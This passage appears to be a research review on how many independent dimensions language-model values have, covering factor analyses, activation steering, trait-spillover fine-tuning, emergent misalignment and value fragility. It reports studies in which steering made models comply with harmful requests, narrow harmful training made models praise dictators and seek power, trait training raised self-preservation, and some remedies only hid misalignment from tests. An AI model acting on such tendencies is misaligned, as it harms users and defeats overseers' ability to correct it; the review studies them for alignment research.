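Xiao and colleagues ran separate principal component analyses on people and models. Explaining 80% of the variance took 18 components for people and 14 for models. The two groups differed more in how much they varied than in the number of components. Along the 18 components that best describe people's disagreements, the models varied only about a third as much as people did.

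The figures 14 and 18 aren't fully comparable. The analysis of models used 120 sets of answers from only 24 models, so the differences between the models' average answers can span at most 23 dimensions, whereas the 42 disputes allow up to 55. A smaller number of independent respondents tends to lower the count, while random variation between a model's repeated answers raises it. Answers from different models were only about 1.8 times as far apart as answers from the same model, so this random variation probably makes up around 30% of the total variation. Drawing groups of 24 people at random and counting their components would show how much of the gap comes from the smaller sample.

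### What is left to count

As models' values converge, the differences between models become smaller and harder to detect. Suppose a set of models differs in ten independent ways, each with a variance of 1, and random noise adds a variance of 0.2 in every direction. A large enough sample would reveal all ten differences. If the models converge until each difference has a variance of 0.02, the noise variance is ten times as large, and a study of 25 or 50 models may find none of them. The measured number of between-model dimensions then falls, even though no model has lost any of its values.

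Factor analysis can also make small differences look important. Because it usually standardises every item, a question on which models differ by a hundredth of a point counts as much as one on which they differ by three points. A factor that accounts for half the variance among models may therefore describe a trivial disagreement.

The models' agreement about ownership may reflect several considerations. On average, the models gave the maker 21 points less when the material was gold than when it was wild grass. They gave a later holder 16 points more in cases where other people recognised that person as the owner, and they gave more to someone who had cared for a dog than to someone who had used an ordinary object. All three patterns would be hard to explain with one consideration, but the disputes differ in several details at once, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of each.

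## Value directions inside the network and under training

When two models divide ownership in the same way, comparing their answers can't show how many considerations they weigh. Researchers have tried two more direct approaches. One is to look for directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to traits or values. The other is to train a model towards one trait and measure the effect on the others, which is necessary for counting separately trainable dimensions.

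### From activations to a direction

A hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of axes, one for each of its numbers. To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect some replies that express it and some that don't. They average the hidden states over the tokens of each reply, then subtract the average of one group from the average of the other:

v = mean h (trait expressed) − mean h (trait not expressed)

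Suppose hidden states had only three numbers and averaged (2, 5, 1) in replies that express ambition and (1, 5, 3) in the others. Subtracting the second average from the first would give the direction for ambition, (1, 0, −2). This method has no weights to fit, unlike the linear probes that Mazeika and colleagues trained to read utilities.

Subtracting averages finds whatever differs between the two groups, including their vocabulary and subject matter. Researchers therefore also *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its hidden states while it writes:

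h′ = h + αv

If moving a model's hidden states along a trait's direction makes its replies express more of that trait, the direction influences what the model writes. Directions can overlap. If the directions for ambition and power each have a length of 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.6, moving a hidden state two units along the ambition direction also moves it 1.2 units along the power direction.

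### The space of characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed such averages for 275 roles, including editor, jester and oracle, played by three open models. They combined five prompts for each role with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A language model separated the replies that were fully in character from those in which the role-playing model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's features. For each group with at least ten replies, the researchers averaged the hidden states in a middle layer to get a vector, so one role could have two vectors.

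The researchers subtracted the average of all the vectors and ran a principal component analysis on each model:

| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 |

These numbers are small for spaces with thousands of dimensions, but they differ almost fivefold between models that played the same characters. Only the first component is clearly common to all three models. It has characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, and the roles' positions on it correlate at more than 0.92 between any two models. The second component is similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89), separating swarms and hives from teenagers and amateurs, but it is different in Gemma.

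When a model answers as the ordinary Assistant, its average hidden state is almost at the consultant end of the first component and nearer the middle on the others. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an *Assistant Axis* as this average minus the model's average hidden state when fully playing characters. Steering models away from the Assistant made them more likely to give themselves human names and life stories. Keeping Qwen and Llama from moving too far from the Assistant cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a character to get round safety training, without lowering their scores on four tests of ability.

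The components describe how one network's characters differ, not how many considerations matter to any one of them. Two characters could score similarly on every major component and still disagree about eating animals. Averaging over 240 questions also removes most of the information about a character's views on any particular subject.

On 18,777 ordinary replies, the persona components explained only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in hidden states. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies. Most of it probably does, but some could reflect a value that matters only for certain topics.

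Gemma 2 27B is available in both base and post-trained versions, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the base version. The first three components were nearly the same in both, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. However, the base model was given replies generated by the post-trained model, so the match shows that pre-training is enough to distinguish these characters in text, but not that it is enough to play them.

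A steering test gives better evidence that the axis affects a base model's writing. The researchers took the Assistant Axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, added it to the base versions, and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. This fits the proposal in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training draws out a character the network learned in pre-training.

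### Directions for Schwartz's ten values

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied the same subtraction to Schwartz's ten values. They had models answer 26,334 questions from real chatbot users, once with no special instructions and once with a prompt to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini labelled which replies expressed the value. This gave two directions per value, an *intrinsic* one from replies without the prompt and a *prompted* one from replies with it. They then computed a shared axis for each value, the single direction that best represents both.

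In the middle of Qwen2.5-7B, two principal components explain 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes. Ten directions have at most nine components after their mean is subtracted. If all nine explained equal shares of the variance, two would explain only 22%, so the ten axes are far from independent. When plotted on the two components, the axes form groups that match the four sectors of Schwartz's circle fairly well. The differences between intrinsic and prompted directions don't form a circle.

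Similarity in meaning alone could produce much of this pattern. Pellert and colleagues recovered a similar circle from the wording of questionnaire items. Replies about achievement and power probably share many words and topics, which would bring their average hidden states close together. The 72.5% also comes from one layer of one fairly small model, and the remaining 27.5% of the variance could include differences between values that are neighbours on the map.

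But the directions do influence answers. On the English version of Schwartz's six-point questionnaire, adding a value's intrinsic direction to Qwen2.5-7B raised its rating of that value by an average of 1.86 points. Adding the prompted direction raised it by 2.44. In a benchmark of text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while steering towards benevolence reduced both.

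Prompted directions also share a component unrelated to the specific value. When Han, Lim and colleagues subtracted each intrinsic direction from the prompted one, the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B along the average difference while a prompt urged it to comply with harmful requests. On one set of requests, the prompt's success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2%, so telling a model to hold a value seems to make it more obedient in general. This may partly explain why models exaggerate when they play people with stated values, as Rozen and colleagues found.

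Steering can show that two values overlap inside a network, but not that training has to change them together. Training can adjust any of the network's weights, so it could change one value while barely affecting the other.

### Training one trait and measuring the rest

In October 2026, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, published the broadest test so far of what moves with what. They chose 24 traits, including honesty and humility, care for animals, power-seeking, claims of sentience and approval of rule-based ethics. They tried to strengthen each one in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods:

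- A system prompt told the model to show the trait.
- Eight example replies in the prompt demonstrated it.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 50 such replies.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own replies according to how strongly they showed the trait.

The base model had no system prompt, and Nemotron had no examples in the prompt. For seven traits, the researchers also fine-tuned each model in the opposite direction.

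After each change, the researchers measured all 24 traits, using at least 100 test questions per trait. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, first judged whether a reply revealed anything about the trait and then scored it from 0 to 100. The researchers had already removed or rewritten questions whose reference answers also differed on several other traits. Otherwise, a question meant to measure kindness might also have measured honesty, and the two traits would have appeared to change together.

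They converted each score s to a scale that gives more room to differences near the ends:

log( (s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s) )

On this scale, a rise from 90 to 99 counts about five times as much as one from 50 to 60. They averaged the result over the test questions and divided by a standard deviation for that trait. The *spillover* from trait A to trait B is the change in B's value after they strengthened A.

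The researchers left out 24 of 240 attempts because the method failed to strengthen the intended trait. In the other 216, and in the 21 runs that trained in the opposite direction, other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target (median ratio 0.27, ignoring direction). The spillover tended to be larger when the target moved further.

### Three factors

The altered versions of a model can serve as respondents in a factor analysis. Hunter and colleagues used 89 altered versions of Qwen3.5-9B, 75 of its base model and 73 of Nemotron. They analysed each set separately, using the 19 traits that correspond most closely to human personality, and subtracted the average for each method. Parallel analysis supported three factors for the two Qwen models and four for Nemotron, but the researchers kept three for every model. The table gives the average loadings.

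| Factor | Traits that load on it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73, claiming sentience 0.54, acquiring resources 0.51 |
| 2 | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, caring about animals 0.59, virtue ethics 0.50, spitefulness −0.44, neuroticism −0.43 |
| 3 | Honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

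Each model's factors had a congruence of at least 0.92 with the average of the other two models' factors. When the researchers shuffled each trait's scores to destroy the correlations, the congruence was below 0.58 in 95% of cases. The match clearly isn't due to chance, but the three models aren't independent tests. Two of them share the same pre-training. All three were altered towards the same traits using the same example replies, and were scored by the same judge on the same questions. Any unintended cue in the examples for one trait would have affected all three models.

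The three factors account for about half of the variance. Some of the other half is noise, but some probably arises because training can change one trait more than the rest. Suppose each of 24 runs moves its own target by 1 and every other trait by 0.27. For any one trait, the run aimed at it contributes 1 to the sum of squared changes, and the other 23 contribute 23 × 0.27², or about 1.7. More than a third of the trait's variation then comes from the run that targeted it, and much of that is specific to the trait. A factor analysis counts this specific part as uniqueness, along with the noise, although it is what we would expect to see if traits could be trained separately.

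Utilitarian ethics and self-preservation belong to no factor. The largest average loading is −0.29 for utilitarian ethics and only −0.07 for self-preservation. Training on harmless traits raised self-preservation more often than any other worrying trait, which the three factors would not predict.

The three-factor result also depends on the set of traits. An earlier version of the study, with a different set, had six factors. When the researchers used only the versions of each model fine-tuned to strengthen a trait, parallel analysis supported one or two factors. Each model had only 14 to 18 such versions, too few to tell whether fine-tuning produces fewer dimensions than the four methods combined.

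### Effects that run one way

Training one trait can change another, and the size of this spillover often depends on which trait is trained. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by 0.08. Factor analysis can't represent this difference because it starts from correlations, which are the same in both directions.

Fine-tuning on one value can shift others in the opposite direction from what the factors suggest. Virtue ethics and spitefulness have opposite signs on the second factor, yet fine-tuning on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56 on average. Cooperation is on the same factor as honesty and humility, but fine-tuning on it made models more willing to comply with harmful requests (+0.84), more punitive (+0.62), and less agreeable and less caring towards the user (−0.52 each). The largest effect of this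 kind came from training models to claim sentience, which raised self-preservation by 1.10.

The example replies may cause some of these effects. Fifty replies written to show cooperation also share a tone, a length and an attitude to rules, and supervised fine-tuning teaches all of these. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what the examples taught from links between traits inside the network. Reinforcement learning is a useful comparison because the model writes its own replies and the reward depends only on the target trait. Its spillover was much more symmetric, with the effect of trait B on trait A predicting the effect of A on B at a rank correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning.

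### How predictable the spillover is

The researchers tried several ways to predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the rank correlation between each prediction and the measured changes.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| Prompting the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the model on other traits | 0.58 |
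| Reinforcement learning on the same trait and model | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on replies that target no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

Even the best prediction explains only about half of the variance in the ranks (0.71² = 0.50), and it requires results from the same training on other models. The low figure for reinforcement learning is more informative about dimensions, because it shows that the links between traits aren't a fixed property of the network. The two methods strengthened the same traits in the same models but had different side effects, so a developer may be able to avoid some side effects by changing the method.

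The third row of the table shows that much of the spillover depends little on the target. Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more often (+0.72 on average), refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user (−0.99), whatever the researchers fine-tuned it on. They call this *drift*. Across the 24 traits, drift correlates at 0.88 with the difference between the base version and the post-trained one, so further training seems to undo part of the post-training. Fine-tuning on neutral replies had similar but smaller effects.

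Drift also appears inside the network. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits and computed the average change in its hidden states for each trait on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes had a positive cosine similarity, even for traits that were opposites in behaviour. A common component made up about half the length of each change. After the researchers removed it, the changes for opposite traits still didn't point in opposite directions, and only one of the six behavioural factors in that version, empathy, reappeared more clearly than chance would produce. So, at least with this method, counting dimensions in hidden states can't replace counting them in behaviour.

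### Preferences from a simulated assembly

A developer may want to change many preferences at once. Mazeika and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. On questions not used in training, the model's disagreement with the assembly's majority fell from 26.8% to 9.4%.

For each question, Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens, and the share who voted for an outcome, p, became the target. Training minimised

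−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The loss is smallest when the model picks each outcome as often as the citizens do. A second term penalised changes to the model's hidden states on ordinary conversations, to protect its other abilities.

The new test questions probably reused outcomes from the training questions. The researchers drew 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes and trained on 80% of them, so an average outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. The model could therefore do well on the test by learning roughly how much the assembly liked each outcome and comparing the two in each question. This is still more than memorising answers, and it fits the finding that a utility function describes such choices well.

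The training also reduced the model's left-leaning political bias. On open-ended questions, the share of answers that matched the highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, so the new preferences carried over to free answers slightly less well than the old ones had.

None of this shows that training can change some preferences and leave others alone, because the assembly supplied targets for the whole range of outcomes. The second term doesn't show it either, since hidden states on ordinary conversations can stay similar while choices about other topics, such as animal welfare, change. A direct test would be to train the model only on the assembly's views about taxes and immigration, then refit its utilities for lives, animals and personal gifts. If those utilities stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the preferences are separable.

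The targets are also a questionable measure of public opinion. The prompt told simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones, so these instructions influenced the assembly's majority view.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

The best-known evidence that values change together comes from training models on harmful examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then recommended crimes and praised dictators when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, so it seems to depend on what the examples imply about the character writing the code.

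The size of the effect depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Nadaf looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-14B. He had the model read the same replies after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in hidden states came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subject areas, he kept the four main directions of this difference. The four sets overlapped by 0.51, where 1 is complete overlap, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

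He then removed these directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model that had received no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong causal evidence that a small part of the network's activity, present before the harmful training, produces the broad misalignment in this model. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment didn't separate the broad misalignment from the narrow behaviour.

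Other work suggests that learning a narrow harmful task is hard to separate from becoming broadly misaligned. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning lead to a common internal direction, and argue that becoming broadly misaligned fits the training data better and more stably than learning only the narrow task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for a narrower solution. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They changed only the schedule in that search, so a different method might still find such a solution.

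*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often had quite different profiles across eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humans. A single direction for general badness would make every misaligned model bad in much the same way. The study used eight open models and 13 sets of training data, measured each behaviour separately, and left out questions on the subject of the training. It also cites an earlier finding that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, whereas training on bad advice makes them recommend harmful things.

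Both results can be true if harmful training strengthens a common tendency and the dataset affects how that tendency appears. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so some differences between profiles may be specific to a single run. But their comparison models, trained on harmless answers to the same prompts, showed almost none of the effect.

The trait experiments also count against a single dimension of badness, because training a model to be spiteful seems to affect its other bad traits more than training it to be ambitious does. In Hunter and colleagues' study, fine-tuning a model to be narcissistic, power-seeking or eager for resources hardly changed its spitefulness (−0.05, +0.12 and −0.17). But fine-tuning for spitefulness raised compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, punitiveness by 0.65 and power-seeking by 0.43.

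Emergent misalignment may also be less regular than early reports suggested. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it was sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for reply length. Nadaf's fine-tuning on code didn't reproduce the original contrast. Models trained on the security-course version gave misaligned answers at least as often (4.5 to 8.0%) as those trained on the plain version (1.8 to 5.2%).

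### Attempts to change one trait alone

None of these experiments changed one trait without changing others. The closest result was to limit when the unwanted changes appear. Hunter and colleagues describe *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to each training prompt. The model learns the behaviour as a response to that request, and misalignment spreads less when the request is absent. Similarly, when the training data includes insecure code only in response to prompts with a certain trigger, the model becomes broadly misaligned only when the trigger appears.

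These methods separate a model's behavior by situation rather than separating its traits from one another. Domingues and colleagues note that existing remedies reduce emergent misalignment without fully removing it, and that some only hide it, so the model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data. A developer who measured the other traits only under ordinary prompts would wrongly conclude that they hadn't changed.

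## What the findings imply about degrees of freedom

The training experiments never managed to change one trait alone. Surveys of finished models keep finding a small number of factors. Together these results make it tempting to conclude that a model's values have few *degrees of freedom*, meaning quantities that training can set independently. Written out, the argument from the surveys has three premises and a conclusion:

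1. Models' answers to questions about values vary along a few factors.
2. Those factors reflect the models' values.
3. The ways in which models differ are all there is to a model's values.
4. Therefore, a trained model's values have few degrees of freedom.

### From few factors to few degrees of freedom

The claim that answers vary along a few factors has decent support, since studies with quite different material each kept only a handful. But the number kept depends heavily on the analyst, as when Contreras chose five factors over 19. A safer claim is that a few factors account for a large share of the variance in some sets of answers, which allows for many smaller dimensions.

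The best evidence that such measurements reflect values comes from outside the surveys. Steering a model towards power made it seek more power in games, and the utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted predicted new choices well. But neither result concerns the factors found by comparing models, and the evidence for those is weaker. On a personality test, models' habit of answering high or low affected their scores more than the traits did, and their descriptions of themselves barely predicted their replies. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also reports that deployment context shifts a model's preferences between countries. A factor might therefore describe only how models answer in one setting, so researchers need to check each factor against behaviour.

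The third premise has a practical case behind it, though few people would defend it explicitly. If every model already holds a particular value, developers get that value without trying and only need to worry about the values that vary. On this view, nothing important is lost when a factor analysis drops the items that every model answers the same way.

Factor analysis misses a value that every model holds equally, but that value can still be lost. In emergent misalignment, for example, training GPT-4o on insecure code weakened restraints that ordinary assistants share. Factor analysis also misses mistakes that every model shares. If every model undervalued the interests of future people to the same degree, there would be no variance to analyse, just as there would be none if every model weighted those interests correctly.

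The third premise is therefore false, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the surveys, however good the factor analysis is.

### How much a ranking leaves open

A utility function describes one model and gives each outcome a single number, but that doesn't make the model's values one-dimensional. Having one number per outcome and having one dimension differ in how much information it takes to record the model's choices.

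A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs. If the choices between the outcomes in each pair follow no pattern, recording them takes one bit (a single yes or no) per pair, or 124,750 bits. If the choices are perfectly transitive, recording the ranking is enough. There are 500! possible rankings (500 × 499 × 498 × ... × 1), so specifying one takes log₂ 500!, or about 3,767 bits.

Perfect transitivity removes 97% of the information, which is a real achievement for a model. But about 7.5 bits per outcome remain, and transitivity alone doesn't explain why an outcome ranks where it does, since a random ranking would also be perfectly coherent. *Incoherent Values?* mentions a related complaint by philosophers, that utility representations of a fixed set of preferences "come cheap".

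To show that a model has few within-model dimensions, researchers need a rule that predicts the utilities from a few features. The simplest is a weighted sum:

U(o) = w₁f₁(o) + w₂f₂(o) + … + wₖfₖ(o)

Here f₁(o) could be the number of lives an outcome saves and f₂(o) the money it brings the user. Once the feature scores are known, only the k weights can vary, and varying them produces surprisingly few rankings.

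With two features, every pair of weights is a point on a plane. For each pair of outcomes, the weights that make the two exactly equal lie on a line through the origin, and the ranking changes only when the weights cross such a line. At most 124,750 lines cut the plane into at most 249,500 sectors, so picking out the ranking takes no more than 18 bits. With k weights and m boundaries, the number of regions is at most

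2 [ C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, k−1) ]

where C(m−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m−1. For 500 outcomes, this gives the following limits:

| Rule | Most bits needed to pick out the ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 feature | 1 |
| 2 features | 18 |
| 5 features | 64 |
| 10 features | 135 |
| 50 features | 622 |
| No rule (any ranking) | 3,767 |

These figures exclude the information needed to describe the features and score the outcomes on them. Even so, the figure rises sharply, from 64 for preferences with five within-model dimensions to 3,767 for preferences that are merely coherent. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a separate mean and variance to each of their 500 outcomes, so their good fit is compatible with any row of the table.

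### Counting features by prediction

The direct test is to measure how well a growing number of features predicts a model's choices. A researcher would score every outcome on a long list of features, such as lives saved, money, fairness, legality and effects on animals, then fit the weights on some of the outcomes. The researcher would then test whether the resulting rule predicts choices between the remaining outcomes.

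Holding out pairs, as Mazeika and colleagues did, isn't enough, because their held-out pairs consisted of outcomes that already had fitted utilities. Unlike a rule based on features, a model with one utility per outcome can't predict preferences about an outcome it wasn't fitted to.

The researcher would then plot held-out accuracy against the number of features. For GPT-4o, separate utilities predicted 92% of unseen choices, which gives a rough ceiling. If five features reached 90% on new outcomes and the next fifty added almost nothing, that would be good evidence of few within-model dimensions, at least for that list. A curve still climbing at fifty features would be good evidence against there being so few. A curve that levelled off at 75% would be harder to interpret, because the missing accuracy could come from features nobody thought to include.

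The features have to describe the outcomes without evaluating them. A feature like "how good the outcome is" would probably predict most choices by itself, but only because whoever scored the outcomes had already combined all the considerations into one score.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) offers one way to build the list. A language model compares items two at a time, lists the features on which they differ and marks which item has more of each. Another call merges features that differ only in wording, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into scores. The researchers tested the method on 200 cover letters in which they had planted known features, 16 of which it was supposed to find. It found all 16, whereas a model given the whole set at once missed some and combined others.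 When applied to values, the method could still miss a consideration that affects choices if the comparing model never lists it.

Rare features are a bigger problem. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between baby names, numbers and invented cities, and examined 29 features that might influence the choice. When two names differed in how many rare letters they had, Gemini 3 Flash picked the one with more 97% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini 94%. But only 6% of the 200 pairs, or about a dozen, differed in this way. Guessing on those pairs would lower a rule's accuracy by less than three points, even though the feature seems to settle nearly every choice where it comes up.

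The same could happen with a far more important value. If five of 500 outcomes involve torture, only about 2% of random pairs include one of them. Even if a model gave absolute priority to preventing torture, leaving that feature out would hardly lower the curve. The test therefore needs many outcomes for each value of interest, and enough close comparisons that a rough sense of good and bad isn't sufficient.

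No published study appears to have run this test on a broad set of outcomes, though several come close. Blumer and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to models' choices, and several features had an effect even for baby names. Models favoured names that start with a vowel and names popular in 2020, and avoided names popular in 1960. Such choices are trivial, and some of the features overlap, but the results don't suggest that one or two features determine what models choose.

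Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, studied people's choices instead. A language model wrote reasons for choosing each option, then condensed them into ten named dimensions for moral dilemmas and ten for films. Biasing a statistical model of people's preferences towards these dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, in experiments with about 450 people each. This supports the idea that a few nameable dimensions account for much of what matters to people's choices in a narrow area.

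The same study reports that ten to fifteen dimensions capture only 14 to 17% of the variance between the embeddings of the options for dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for chatbot replies. These low percentages are not evidence against low-dimensional preferences, because the embeddings also differ in wording and in many other ways that don't affect anyone's choice.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) compares predictions from choice models of increasing complexity, but it measures complexity by the number of rankings, not features. In its choice model, a language model draws one of several rankings at random and then chooses according to it, with some noise. The paper tests seven open language models on four tasks with 50 items each. Allowing up to five rankings usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as allowing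 only one. On moral dilemmas about a runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

These numbers don't count a model's values, because a single ranking could depend on fifty features. Conversely, four of the seven models had an effective number above two when asked which of two American cities has more people, even though population is the only relevant feature. The extra rankings in that case reflect confusion about particular cities, such as Denver, which DeepSeek-R1 14B sometimes placed third and sometimes 41st.

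Chawla and colleagues also argue that no single ranking with random noise explains the inconsistencies they found. Their statistical test assumes that every item has the same amount of noise, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance. Outcomes with unequal variances can fail the test even if all the choices come from one ranking. Some of the cycles are harder to attribute to noise. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete.

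### What a factor leaves free

Even a real factor doesn't fully determine the traits that load on it. In the training experiments by Hunter and colleagues, three factors explained about half of the variance. Even if they explained 60% of a trait's variance, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation √0.4, or about 0.63, times the trait's own. Knowing the factors exactly would therefore narrow the trait's spread by only about 37%.

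This risk grows with the number of traits. A developer might train a model until the factors predict a score one standard deviation above average on each of 24 such traits. If the remainders follow a normal distribution, each trait still has about a 6% chance of being below average. If the remainders are also independent, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the 24 traits will be below average, even though the developer got every factor right.

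Part of the unexplained variance is measurement error, which doesn't affect what the model does. If half of that variance were error, the real spread would be √0.2, or about 0.45.

How much a difference of 0.63 standard deviations matters also depends on how widely the models vary. It is too small to care about among finished models that are nearly identical on some trait, but among copies of a model that researchers have deliberately pushed in different directions, it can separate a model that helps with a crime from one that refuses.

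### When the remainder matters

For everyday decisions, a model with slightly wrong values may do nearly as well as one with the right values. Suppose its scores for the available options correlate with ours at √0.6, or 0.77, and both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. The option it scores highest out of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on its scores and 0.90 on ours. Out of a thousand options, the figures are 3.24 and 2.51. We lose 23% of the possible gain in both cases, but choosing from more options still gives us better results.

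That calculation assumes that the correlation holds among the most extreme options, and AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether it would. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claims that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance of human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". In his best-known example, a mind that shared almost all our values but never got bored might find one ideal experience and replay it forever. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility more carefully as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation.

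Whether this is true depends a lot on how values combine. Suppose a model has ten units of resources to divide among ten goods, such as friendship, novelty and freedom. Its values include only nine of the goods, and it allocates nothing to the tenth.

If the worth of the result is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, an even split is worth 10. The model's split is worth 9 × √(10/9), or 9.49, so leaving out one value reduces the worth by about 5%. If the worth is the product of the ten amounts, an even split is worth 1 and the model's split is worth 0. Yudkowsky's claim is in effect that the product is closer to the truth for more than one human value.

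Giving a value too little weight is less harmful than leaving it out. If the model spends 1% of the resources on the tenth good instead of 10%, the product comes to about 0.24, a severe loss but not a total one. In factor analysis, the part of a trait that the factors don't explain usually means that a model holds some value more or less strongly than expected. A value absent from every model would be much worse, and factor analysis can't detect it.

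*On the fragility of values* gives a reason for optimism about small errors in an agent's values. It considers an agent that maximises W + U, where U is the right utility function and W is something else. If W can change the total by at most one unit, the agent will never give up more than one unit of U for it, so the resulting world is good as long as one unit is a small amount of U. Values would then be fragile mainly while someone is still trying to define them, and fairly robust once they are completely written down.

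This helps with an unwanted extra value, provided its influence has a limit, but not when U itself is missing something. One reply to that second case, in the discussion of the essay, is that the world can contain plenty of something nobody aims for, as the modern economy produces carbon dioxide. But a by-product lasts only as long as it takes few resources to produce, and an agent that searches hard enough for ways to save resources may find a way to do without it.

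How much a remainder matters therefore depends on how much power the model has and how hard it searches. Quite large errors in values are tolerable in an assistant that suggests five restaurants, but even small ones might not be in a system that redesigns an economy over decades with nobody able to correct it.

### If training moves values in bundles

The most promising argument for few effective dimensions is based on what happens when someone changes a model, and it doesn't depend on the surveys. If training shifts values in groups, a developer may only have to get the group right, rather than each value separately.

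Characters in human writing are a plausible source of such bundles. People who are honest with strangers are often kind to them too, and a network that learns to imitate people will learn which traits go together. If post-training mostly selects a character the network already knows, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose, it needs far less information than it would to build one from scratch. If a network had learned a million characters in pre-training, picking one would take about 20 bits, whereas setting each of 100 independent values to one of four levels would take 200. Marks and colleagues suggest, as Hunter and colleagues recount, that putting more admirable AI characters into the training data could help alignment. If values come in bundles, a network could learn many of those values at once from a convincing example of a good AI.

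*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) finds that word meanings have relatively few dimensions in models' embeddings, and suggests that features such as kind–cruel and safe–unsafe may share a small common space. A shared space would simplify "identification, auditing, and control". But the finding is about what a model represents, and a model can represent cruelty and danger as related without avoiding either.

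Experiments that change one trait and measure the others are better evidence than correlations across finished models. If ten careful developers train their models to be both honest and kind, and ten careless ones train for neither, honesty and kindness will correlate strongly across the twenty models because of the developers' habits, even if training could easily have changed one trait without the other. But when researchers train a model for honesty alone and its kindness also rises, those habits can't explain the increase.

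In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change and followed a similar pattern across models. Results from the other models predicted a given model's side effects with a rank correlation of 0.83 for system prompts and 0.63 for reinforcement learning, with fine-tuning in between.

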